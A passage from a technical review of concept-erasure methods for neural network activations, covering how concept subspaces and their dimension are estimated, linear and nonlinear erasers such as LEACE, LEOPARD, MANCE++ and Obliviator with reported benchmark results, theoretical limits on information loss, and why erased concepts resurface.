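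An analysis of m components can't find more than m dimensions, but keeping every component is no safer. If two classes have 250 examples each and a researcher keeps all 499 components, whitening places the 500 points at equal distances from one another. Every way of dividing them into two equal classes then looks the same, and all 499 SAVE eigenvalues equal exactly 1. The method would report 499 dimensions for both gender labels and shuffled labels.

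Choosing m from the data doesn't remove the problem. *Order Determination for Spiked Models* (2019) warns that a few very large eigenvalues can hide the gaps between smaller ones, so that criteria based on those gaps find too few dimensions.

PCA can also discard the concept. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models play 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from the activations with a nearest-neighbour classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.771 with all 4,096 coordinates, 0.909 with ten directions taken from a linear probe, and 0.749 with the top ten principal components. Even 50 components did no better than the full activations on any of the three models.

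Shrinkage usually means adding a constant τ to the variance in every direction, which makes the covariance matrix invertible but also changes the relative sizes of the SIR eigenvalues. Suppose differences between class means account for half the variance along each of two directions, one with a total variance of 10 and the other with 0.1. Without shrinkage, both directions have an eigenvalue of 0.5. With τ = 1, the eigenvalues become 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and 0.05/1.1 ≈ 0.05, so counting those above 0.1 gives one dimension instead of two.

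Some versions of shrinkage don't work. *A Note on Sliced Inverse Regression with Regularizations* (2011), by the same three statisticians, examines a published method that chooses directions by minimising a penalised error. They prove that this error either has no minimum or is minimised at zero, which gives no direction.

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to assume sparsity. Their method keeps the coordinates whose averages vary most with the label and assumes that the rest don't matter. In a neural network, this means assuming that the concept is concentrated in a few coordinates of the activations. If two class means are 2 apart along a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, then with 250 examples per class the gap is about 22 times its standard error. If a rotation spreads the same gap evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate's share is 0.03, about a third of its standard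 error. The method would find the concept easily in the first case and miss it in the second, although the two sets of activations contain the same information.

### Five estimators on the same activations

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace in their May 2026 framework. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis find the directions that best separate the classes, while centroid PCA finds those in which the class means vary. The other two are LEACE and the covariance between activations and labels, which is the basis of SAL. None of the five methods estimates the subspace's dimension. In the main comparison, it is set by the number of classes.

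The text model was BERT, with gender and profession as concepts. The speech model was HuBERT, with 39 speech sounds and the identity of the speaker. Each subspace went through four tests, all with linear probes:

- Retention is how accurately a probe predicts the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage, as before, is the accuracy after removal.
- Purity is the error rate when a probe inside the subspace predicts a different concept.
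- Interference is the error rate for that other concept after removal.

The results, as percentages, show how much the choice of estimator matters:

| Estimator | Gender leakage | Speech-sound retention | Speech-sound leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.7 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
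| Centroid PCA | 58.2 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Covariance | 58.6 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
| LEACE | 58.6 | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Full activations | 99.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Guessing | 53.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

All five gender subspaces had a retention of about 99%, so it takes the leakage column to tell them apart.

In every column, LEACE is within 0.1 points of discriminant analysis on retention and of the covariance method on leakage. This is expected from the algebra, because LEACE measures a concept by the coordinates that discriminant analysis finds and removes it along the directions that the covariance method finds. Much of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from using one set of directions to both measure and remove the concept.

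Removing LEACE's gender subspace raised the error rate for profession only slightly, from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

Naowarat and colleagues varied the dimension only for speaker identity. They estimated speaker subspaces with LEACE from 1,172 people and tested them on 40 others. Leakage was 39.7% with 40 dimensions, 23.8% with 100, 15.4% with 200 and 6.9% with 500. It reached the guessing rate of 2.7% only at 768 dimensions, which is the whole space. These results show no clear cutoff, so the number of dimensions one reports depends on how much leakage one accepts.

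### Choosing the dimension by prediction

In *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the dimension by testing predictions instead of eigenvalues. Their method, predictive order determination, learns an ordered list of directions from part of the data. It then trains one predictor on the first d directions and another on the full list, and compares their losses on held-out examples. Starting from d = 0, it adds directions until the first predictor's loss is no longer significantly higher.

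If both predictors are equally good, their losses on the same held-out examples nearly cancel, and the usual significance test is no longer valid. Yu and colleagues therefore score the two predictors on sets of examples that only partly overlap. In their simulations, the sets shared 80% of their examples.

The significance level caps the chance of reporting too many dimensions, and the theory also bounds the chance of reporting too few. The loss determines which dimension the method estimates. With class labels, cross-entropy and flexible enough predictors, the method estimates the dimension of the central subspace. For the round and tall clouds, the dimension it estimates is two with a flexible predictor and one with a linear predictor.

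This answer is better than a bare count, but it is still limited by the shortage of data. With 500 held-out examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 1.6 points, so the method will often miss a direction that adds only one point. It could also report two dimensions for a concept that has one. If the first estimated direction is 71 degrees from the true one, a second direction can improve predictions by supplying part of what the first missed.

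### Controls that make a count readable

Given these problems, a reported number of dimensions means little without comparisons. The easiest comparison is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis, including the step that chooses the number of dimensions. If the analysis finds 12 dimensions for gender and 11 for shuffled labels, the count comes almost entirely from the method. Sun and colleagues ran their linear probe on shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.500, the value expected from guessing.

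Testing random subspaces of the same size shows how much of a concept any set of that many directions would pick up. In HuBERT, random subspaces predicted speech sounds with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for guessing. After fine-tuning BERT to classify professions, Naowarat and colleagues found that random subspaces predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full activations. Saying that a particular 28-dimensional subspace in that model "contains" profession would therefore be true but uninformative.

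A PCA subspace of the same size is a harder comparison, because it captures as much of the activations' variance as possible. The probe's directions clearly beat it for personas on all three of Sun and colleagues' models. For single-sentence sentiment, the advantage largely disappeared, so the persona result doesn't hold for every concept.

Held-out refitting means estimating the subspace on one set of examples, training a new probe on a second and scoring it on a third. Many erasure studies use the same examples for the first two steps. When Naowarat and colleagues reused examples this way for speaker identity, LEACE's 40-dimensional subspace left no leakage, as LEACE guarantees. When they estimated the subspace from 40 other speakers, a new probe identified the speaker 54.4% of the time.

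## Removing a whole subspace and what it costs

Some edits, such as LEACE, remove a concept only in the weak sense that every linear probe for it fails. Removing it in the strong sense means making the edited activations independent of the label, so that no probe of any kind does better than a constant guess. This usually requires removing more than k − 1 directions, and the extra directions often hold useful information.

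### Keeping what lies outside the central subspace

Sufficient dimension reduction suggests a simple recipe for the strong standard, which is to find the central subspace for the concept and keep only what lies outside it. Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, used it to build predictors that don't depend on a protected attribute such as gender. If the columns of B span the subspace that predicts the attribute, they keep the coordinates CᵀX, where C satisfies

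BᵀΣₓC = 0

and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. This makes the kept coordinates uncorrelated with the removed ones.

Without Σₓ, the recipe can fail even when B is exactly right. For the tilted ovals, the central subspace is the direction with weights in the ratio 5 to −3, and the coordinate perpendicular to it still contains about half of the gap between the means. The condition above instead keeps the vertical coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes.

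Tan and colleagues prove that the kept coordinates have zero covariance with the attribute if the data have an elliptically contoured distribution, such as the normal distribution. But zero covariance is only the weak standard. Suppose points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the label is "yes" when the horizontal coordinate is above 0.9 or below −0.9. The central subspace is the horizontal axis, so removing it leaves the vertical coordinate, which has zero covariance with the label. Yet any point more than 0.44 above or below the centre must be a "no", because the disc is too narrow at that height to contain a "yes".

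They add that zero covariance does imply independence if the kept coordinates and the attribute are jointly normal. A yes/no attribute can't be normal, so this doesn't cover gender, the attribute in their own classification tests. Two other conditions together are enough:

- BᵀX contains everything that the activations reveal about the label.
- CᵀX is independent of BᵀX, and not merely uncorrelated with it.

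Someone who sees only CᵀX can then learn about the label only by inferring something about BᵀX, which the second condition rules out. If the activations as a whole are normally distributed, any C that satisfies the equation meets the second condition. The disc violates the second condition. The first condition fails whenever the estimator misses a direction, as SIR does when two classes differ only in spread.

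Tan and colleagues also apply the recipe to a long list of nonlinear features of each input to catch nonlinear patterns. A direction in feature space can correspond to a curve in the original space. For the round and tall clouds, adding the squared vertical coordinate as a feature reduces the number of directions needed to predict the label from two to one. Their experiments on income and criminal reoffending measured fairness by the correlation between predictions and the protected attribute, so they can't confirm that the two are independent.

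Shi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection*, applied the approach to word embeddings and transformer outputs. They estimate the subspace that predicts the sensitive attribute and remove it with an orthogonal projection. As with the tilted ovals, this can leave linear information behind unless the data are whitened first. The method also isn't designed to keep the embeddings useful for other tasks, a problem that a follow-up paper addressed.

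### Separating the task from the sensitive attribute

Suppose that a bank wants to predict income from personal records without using gender. Some directions in the data may help to predict only income, some only gender, and some both. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, keep the directions that predict only the target, then return the shared ones a few at a time. Their method, sequential fair projection, works as follows:

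1. Use SIR, SAVE or directional regression to compute one matrix for the target, M_Y, and one for the sensitive attribute, M_Z.
2. Form the product M_Y Σₓ M_Z, estimate its rank s with the ladle estimator, and solve for its s leading directions. These are the shared directions, ordered by how strongly they relate to both labels.
3. Project the sensitive subspace out of the data and estimate the target's directions again from what remains.
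4. For each m from 0 to s, train a predictor on the directions from step 3 plus the first m shared directions.
5. Among the predictors that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on validation data, choose the fairest.

The product in the second step also picks up directions that are merely correlated. If the target depends on the horizontal coordinate and the attribute on a diagonal one, the two subspaces meet only at the origin, but the product still has rank one. This is useful because exact overlap is rare in real data.

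Their theorem on prediction error splits the mean squared error of the best possible predictor into two parts:

error(m) = E[Var(f*(X) | kept coordinates)] + σ²

Here f*(X) is the best prediction from the full data and σ² is the variance of the noise that no predictor can remove. Restoring shared directions never increases the first term, because extra coordinates can't make the best predictor less accurate. For example, suppose the target is the sum of two independent coordinates, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.25. If only the first coordinate is shared with gender, the error is 1.25 without it and 0.25 with it.

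A second theorem, about fairness, gives a formula for the statistical dependence between the predictions and the attribute, and states that this dependence is zero at m = 0. The proof assumes the zero dependence by taking the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. The claim fails for the tilted ovals, because step 3 projects at a right angle. The theorem also doesn't prove that unfairness rises with every direction returned. It did rise in the paper's simulations, even when the researchers added a term that depends on every coordinate, so that no smaller subspace was sufficient.

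They also tested the method on two real data sets. Adult contains personal records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Bank contains records of a marketing campaign, with age as the sensitive attribute. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions, and the distribution gap is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

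| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Adult distribution gap | Bank accuracy | Bank parity gap | Bank distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 84.9 | 17.4 | 35.1 | 91.2 | 6.7 | 26.3 |
| INLP | 68.3 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| RLACE | 72.8 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Sufficient projection (2024) | 70.5 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 70.8 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Sequential fair projection | 76.9 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 89.7 | 0.5 | 10.6 |

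The new method has the best accuracy of the four erasers and the smallest parity gaps. But about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and about 88% of the clients in Bank turned the offer down, so always guessing the common answer would be almost as accurate and perfectly fair by both measures. The other three erasers are less accurate than that guess, which suggests they are weak baselines. On Adult, the new method also keeps only 91% of the original accuracy, below the 95% that the fifth step requires. The distribution gap, which is the closest of these measures to a test of independence, remains around 10 points on both data sets.

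### Matching whole distributions

Instead of estimating a central subspace, one can search directly for a projection that makes the classes look alike. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD. The user chooses how many dimensions, r, to keep, and gradient descent looks for the orthogonal projection of that rank that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the classes:

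MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are projected activations from one class, y and y′ are from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. If the classes have the same distribution, points are as similar across classes as within them, and the MMD is zero. With the bell-shaped similarity score that LEOPARD uses, an MMD of zero also implies that the classes have the same distribution, so no probe can tell them apart.

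One of their benchmarks, DIAL, consists of tweets that a neural network has encoded as 300-dimensional vectors. Each tweet has a sentiment label and a "race" label, which reflects whether its language resembles African-American or Standard American English. A newly trained nonlinear probe for race would get 50% by guessing:

| Dimensions kept | Race accuracy (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
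| 300 (no erasure) | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| 299 (LEACE) | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| 150 | 82.8 | 74.9 |
| 75 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| 25 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| 15 | 56.8 | 67.4 |

LEACE removes the only direction that linear probes can use, but this lowers the nonlinear probe's accuracy by only 3.5 points. Even after LEOPARD removes 225 directions, the nonlinear probe is right about three quarters of the time. Accuracy declines without a clear cutoff, as it did for speaker identity in HuBERT, so the table doesn't show how many dimensions race occupies. Gradient descent may not find the best projection of each rank, so the results are only upper bounds on what would remain after that projection. LEOPARD's projection does at least preserve sentiment much better than race.

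Race in these vectors may not be confined to a small linear subspace. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, use neural networks to transform the activations instead of projecting them. On DIAL, both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Both figures are better than LEOPARD's with 15 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are inherently limited when the concept is encoded nonlinearly.

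LEOPARD works better when LEACE runs first, because in practice minimising the MMD doesn't make the class means match exactly. On GloVe word vectors, which also have 300 dimensions, a nonlinear probe could still classify words as male-associated or female-associated with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE. With 125 dimensions kept, accuracy fell to 65.6% after LEOPARD alone and to 51.8% after LEACE followed by LEOPARD. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.54 with LEOPARD alone, but only to 0.64 when LEACE ran first.

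Removing gender from the biographies also removes more of the other information. When the combined method kept 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 99.4% to 59.7%, and accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 70.1%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy to 54.1%, about the level of guessing, but also lowered profession accuracy to 54.1%.

### Two covariance directions and many small steps

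MANCE++, the best version of the method from Avitan and colleagues, starts with LEACE and the projection that removes two covariance directions. An iterative stage then edits each activation separately:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept on the current activations, and train a new one every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the probe's output.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, and keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
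4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The third step is based on the idea that natural activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that moving them off this surface damages other concepts.

Avitan and colleagues ran 119 tests. Of these, 39 used text and covered gender, safety, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) in 13 language models. The other 80 used 40 facial attributes in photographs, each with two sets of control attributes. They measured leakage as how much more accurate a new nonlinear probe was than always guessing the most common class. They measured damage as the accuracy lost on a control concept, such as profession when they erased gender.

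On text, with damage limited to one percentage point, average leakage was 18.3 points after LEACE, 9.6 after adding the covariance step, and 1.6 after all of MANCE++. With damage of up to three points, average leakage after MANCE++ fell to 0.0. These averages leave out tests in which a method exceeded the limit on damage. MANCE++ did so in 6 of the 39 tests at the one-point limit and in 2 at the three-point limit.

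The leakage figures are probably somewhat too low. For each test, the researchers chose the round with the least leakage using the same test examples they reported results on. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of one percentage point, so picking the best of up to 60 rounds could easily understate leakage by a point. The probe was also small, with 128 hidden units, and a stronger one might find more leakage.

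Some concepts were much harder to erase than others. After LEACE and the covariance step, a nonlinear probe for sycophancy scored 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for guessing, and Avitan and colleagues consider linear methods sufficient for that concept. At the same stage, the probes for gender and safety still scored 14.8 and 11.5 points above guessing. Removing a third covariance direction didn't help and began to damage the control concepts, so the remaining signal wasn't simply in a few more covariance directions. These results support the first answer for sycophancy, at least in these data, and count against it for gender and safety.

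On photographs, MANCE++ kept damage within one point for 39 of 40 attributes when the control attributes were the five least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Erasing "male" while preserving "wearing lipstick", for example, is hard because each is strong evidence about the other.

Avitan and colleagues credit the surface constraint for the method's precision. Without it, the procedure left 5.7 to 10.0 points of leakage on text. But that version also used one step size for all activations instead of limiting each one's movement separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

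### Encoders trained for independence

A method can also train a neural network, called an encoder, to produce new activations without the concept instead of editing the original coordinates. *Obliviator*, introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), penalises the encoder for dependence between its output and the concept, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of examples, HSIC compares how similar the activations are with how similar the labels are. HSIC is positive if pairs with the same label tend to have similar activations. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that, for suitable similarity scores and unlimited data, a value of zero means the activations are independent of the concept. With a finite sample, a value near zero is weaker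 evidence of independence.

After training the encoder, Obliviator solves an eigenvalue problem to choose which nonlinear features to keep, then repeats both steps on the result. When labels for the main task are available, it can use them to decide what to preserve. An encoder trained too briefly may fail to preserve useful information, and one pretrained too long without the penalty can learn representations too complicated for the penalty to control.

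In Avitan and colleagues' tests on text, Obliviator left an average leakage of 4.3 points when damage was limited to one point, much less than LEACE but more than MANCE++. Its output can also have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case researchers can't simply put it back into the language model.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

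reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code only needs to contain the other information required for an accurate reconstruction.

Their main theorem assumes that every activation is determined by the concept and a second factor, U, which is independent of the concept and contains everything else. It also assumes that no two combinations of the two produce the same activation. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, then the code retains

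I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

where I(X; Z) is the information that the code carries about the activation and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. No other code that is independent of the concept can retain more. The theorem therefore contributes a guarantee about preservation, since erasure is already one of its premises. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach either perfect reconstruction or independence.

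In the biographies, the second factor can't be fully independent of the concept, because it includes profession, which is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that slight dependence reduced performance only slightly. Their method also did well on real data, keeping profession accuracy at about 74% with BERT activations at a gender accuracy of about 56%. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, LEACE followed by LEOPARD kept it at 65.5% at almost the same gender accuracy. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, Simai and colleagues compared methods at a gender accuracy of about 63%, well above guessing, so that result isn't close to full erasure.

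The decoder can also map the code back to an activation of the original size. If it receives the same label for every input, its output depends only on the code and so contains no information about the concept beyond what the code contains. Giving it a different label converts an activation from one value of the concept to another, which is a form of steering.

### The unavoidable cost

Some loss of information is inevitable even with a perfect method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if an edited activation Z reveals nothing about a concept A, then

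I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The edited activation can therefore carry at most as much information about the original as is still missing once the concept's value is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each corresponds to only one value of the concept.

Identifying one of eight equally common words takes 3 bits. If the words are king and queen, uncle and aunt, son and daughter, and actor and actress, gender accounts for one of those bits. An edit that gives both words in a pair the same vector, and a different one for each pair, removes gender completely and keeps the other 2 bits, the most that any complete removal of gender can keep. In general, an edit that removes a concept completely keeps as much information as possible when the original activation can be recovered from the edited activation and the concept. Simai and colleagues' decoder is meant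 to satisfy this same condition.

An edit that keeps more than the maximum must reveal some information about the concept. For example, an edit that keeps 2.5 bits about the word must reveal at least half a bit about gender. The best such edit reveals at most 0.83 bits, according to an upper bound in the same paper.

A concept with two values accounts for at most one bit of information, but a task may depend on that bit. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men and 50% of the women are nurses. If the edited activations are independent of gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of men and women as nurses. Whatever that share is, it differs from 10% and 50% by a total of at least 40 percentage points, so the error rates for men and women add up to at least 40%. Overall accuracy therefore can't exceed 80%, even if the original activations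 identified every nurse. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating this kind of trade-off.

Linear guardedness does less damage to other information. After LEACE, profession accuracy in the biographies was almost unchanged at 79.8%, but a nonlinear probe could still identify gender 98.6% of the time.

### When the choice of eraser makes no difference

Even among linear erasers, some seem to preserve a task better than others. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed one specifically for this purpose. SPLINCE, which an early version of the paper calls SPLICE, extends LEACE with a second requirement. The projection P must remove the covariance between the activations and the concept, but leave the covariance with the task label unchanged:

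PΣ(concept) = 0 and PΣ(task) = Σ(task)

SPLINCE uses the projection that changes the activations least among those that satisfy both conditions. No projection satisfies both if the concept and the task covary with the activations along the same direction.

For example, suppose whitened activations have two coordinates, and the concept covaries only with the first while the task covaries equally with both. LEACE replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂), which removes half of the task's covariance. SPLINCE replaces it with (x₂, x₂), an oblique projection that preserves all of that covariance. The point (3, 1) becomes (0, 1) under LEACE and (1, 1) under SPLINCE.

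But both edits keep only x₂, so a linear classifier with weights (0, 2) on the LEACE output gives the same scores as one with weights (1, 1) on the SPLINCE output. Holsteg and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections with the same kernel, the set of vectors that a projection sends to zero. If a researcher fits a new linear classifier after each projection without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the predictions are identical, provided that the loss has a single minimum. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all have the same kernel when they remove just enough for linear guardedness, as do LEACE and mean projection for a two-valued concept. Their task accuracy after this kind of refitting is therefore the same, and SPLINCE's preserved covariance gives the new classifier no additional information.

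The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE matters again if the new classifier has a penalty on large weights. In the example, the squared weights must sum to 4 on the LEACE output to produce the same scores as weights whose squares sum to 2 on the SPLINCE output, so the penalty suppresses the task more after LEACE. The choice also matters if nothing is refitted. A frozen layer that adds the two coordinates would give the point (3, 1) a score of 4 before erasure, 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE.

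Researchers who edit activations inside a language model are usually in this last situation, because the later layers keep the weights they had before the edit. This could be why LEACE and SAL had such different effects on LLaMA's text predictions. LEACE minimizes the average change to the activations, and SPLINCE protects a task the researcher chooses in advance. Neither method accounts for which changes the later layers are most sensitive to.

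## Why removed attributes and behaviours return

After an edit, a new probe may recover the concept, or the model may resume the behaviour that the edit had suppressed. This can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The estimate of the concept's directions may miss some of them, or sampling error may tilt the ones it finds. Another copy of the information may survive elsewhere in the model. The examples used to fit the edit may not cover later cases. Some edits also add new traces of the label.

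### Directions that the estimate missed

LEACE misses directions in which the classes differ only in spread, so a nonlinear probe can still use them. An edit that removes only the direction one linear probe used can also miss directions that another linear probe could use. Suppose an activation is (y, y), where the label y is +1 or −1. A probe may put all its weight on the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover the label exactly from the second.

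*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to criticise a common experiment. Researchers project a single probe direction out of the running model, find that performance is unchanged, and conclude that the model wasn't using the information. Training another probe afterwards would show whether the projection had removed the information.

To run this check, Jiang trained small models, with four layers and 128 coordinates per activation, on three tasks with known intermediate answers:

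- In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In the permutation task, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values.
- In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The models used five architectures: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a running state instead of using attention. Four training runs for each combination of task and architecture gave 60 models. In 58 of them, removing one direction left a new probe's accuracy within two percentage points of the original probe's.

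Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, stopping earlier if no linear probe beat guessing. Most runs reached the limit, including every run on the bracket task. There, a new probe was still right 31% to 45% of the time, depending on the architecture, compared with 9% for guessing.

Like the earlier INLP counts, these numbers don't measure the dimension of a concept. Parity has two values, so removing one direction with LEACE would stop every linear probe. In the (y, y) example, that direction is the diagonal, and projecting it out leaves nothing for a linear probe to find. Jiang doesn't report a comparison with LEACE.

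### Directions estimated with error

Even a method that aims at the right direction has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose two equally common classes have means a distance Δ apart and the same round, bell-shaped spread, with standard deviation σ in every direction. If the estimated direction is off by an angle θ, projecting it out removes only part of the gap between the means and leaves a gap of Δ sin θ. The best linear probe puts its threshold halfway across the remaining gap, so each mean is Δ sin θ / 2 from the threshold. A new probe therefore has an accuracy of

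Φ(Δ sin θ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

If Δ = 8σ, a probe is right more than 99.99% of the time before the edit. If the removed direction is off by 15 degrees, a gap of about 2.07σ remains, and a new probe is still right 85% of the time.

The size of the error depends on the amount of data. As in the earlier calculation of the angle, sampling noise adds up over the dimensions. With n examples per class and d dimensions, the error in the estimated difference in means has a length of about σ√(2d/n). Mean projection removes the estimated difference completely, so what remains of the true difference is roughly this error. Putting its length into the formula gives an accuracy of

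Φ(√(d/2n))

The remaining gap does not depend on the distance Δ. A stronger concept makes the angle smaller, but each degree of error then leaves a larger gap, and the two effects cancel. With 100 dimensions, a new probe is right 69% of the time if the researcher fitted the edit on 200 examples per class, 59% with 1,000 and 53% with 10,000.

The second formula holds only when the error is small compared with Δ. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, 500 examples and Δ = 2σ, the estimated direction was about 71 degrees off, so the first formula applies. Removing that direction would lower the best probe's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The number d should count only the dimensions in which the activations really vary, which may be far fewer than the number of coordinates. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence on d/n for LEACE in whitened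 coordinates.

Both formulas also assume that the new probe is trained on plenty of fresh data. If the edit is fitted in 100 dimensions on 200 examples per class, a difference-in-means probe trained on another 200 per class would point about 45 degrees away from the remaining gap. It would score about 64% instead of 69%, making the leakage look smaller than it is. He et al. add that LEACE is guaranteed to pass when the probe is trained and tested on the examples used to fit the edit, so passing that test is no evidence that the erasure holds on new data.

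*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) reports this gap between old and new data for features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. After LEACE, a linear classifier still scored 0.585 to 0.598 on held-out data. Separately, the paper found that when LEACE ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding left a trace along a direction with almost no variance, and some classifiers could amplify that trace.

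When leakage comes from estimation error, fitting on four times as many examples roughly halves the probe's advantage over guessing. If the leakage stays the same as the fitting sample grows, a missed direction is the more likely cause.

### Copies elsewhere in the model

An attribute erased at one layer can return at the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that estimates the distance of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of 12 blocks. A linear probe on that output explained 90% of the variation in spatial extent before the edit and none afterwards. After the attention step of the second block, a linear probe explained 91%, almost the same as in the unedited model.

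The design of the edit may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured erasure on the average of a galaxy's 585 tokens. Individual tokens could still differ in ways that cancelled in the average, and attention can recover such differences by weighting tokens unequally. The recovery was also incomplete. At the end of the model, a probe for redshift, which indicates distance, explained 86.5% of the variation, compared with 91.8% without erasure. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered this figure by only about one point.

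Concept scrubbing addresses such copies by applying LEACE at every layer in turn. *LEACE* reports that erasing parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time had only a mild effect in the first seven layers and the largest effect at layer 11. In the same paper, scrubbing parts of speech from every layer of Pythia 6.9B, a 2023 language model, raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces raised it only to 0.66. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that later layers can make up for an edit at a single layer.

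The Pythia result also suggests that scrubbing damaged information other than parts of speech. The scrubbed model did worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency, which ignores the context and gives an error of 2.66. Losing only the parts of speech shouldn't do that. Scrubbing also removes only linear traces, and a layer can turn a nonlinear trace back into a linear one before the next edit.

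Behaviour can also survive an edit because other components compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to ordinary pretraining text and to individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. It found self-repair in many later layers, but the repair was incomplete and varied widely between heads.

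Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair comes from components that were already counteracting the main one, not from a backup that switches on when it fails. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true", and a later neuron subtracts three tenths of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 7. Ablating the first neuron stops both effects, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, as if a backup had supplied the other 3.

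To test whether a backup switches on when a signal is weakened, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They weakened those neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution of 81 later components. In 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. If a backup had switched on, its contribution would have changed little until the signal fell below some level.

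This is good evidence against a switch, at least for these components and this task. The researchers chose the components by the words they promote or suppress, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. If the explanation is right, a behaviour can partly survive an ablation even when the model has no second copy of the information.

Edits can also miss the token embeddings, which represent each token before the first layer. Many methods for removing knowledge make permanent changes to the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) added an embedding edit called EMBER. It splits the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, picks the directions specific to the concept, and subtracts them from the embeddings of the relevant tokens.

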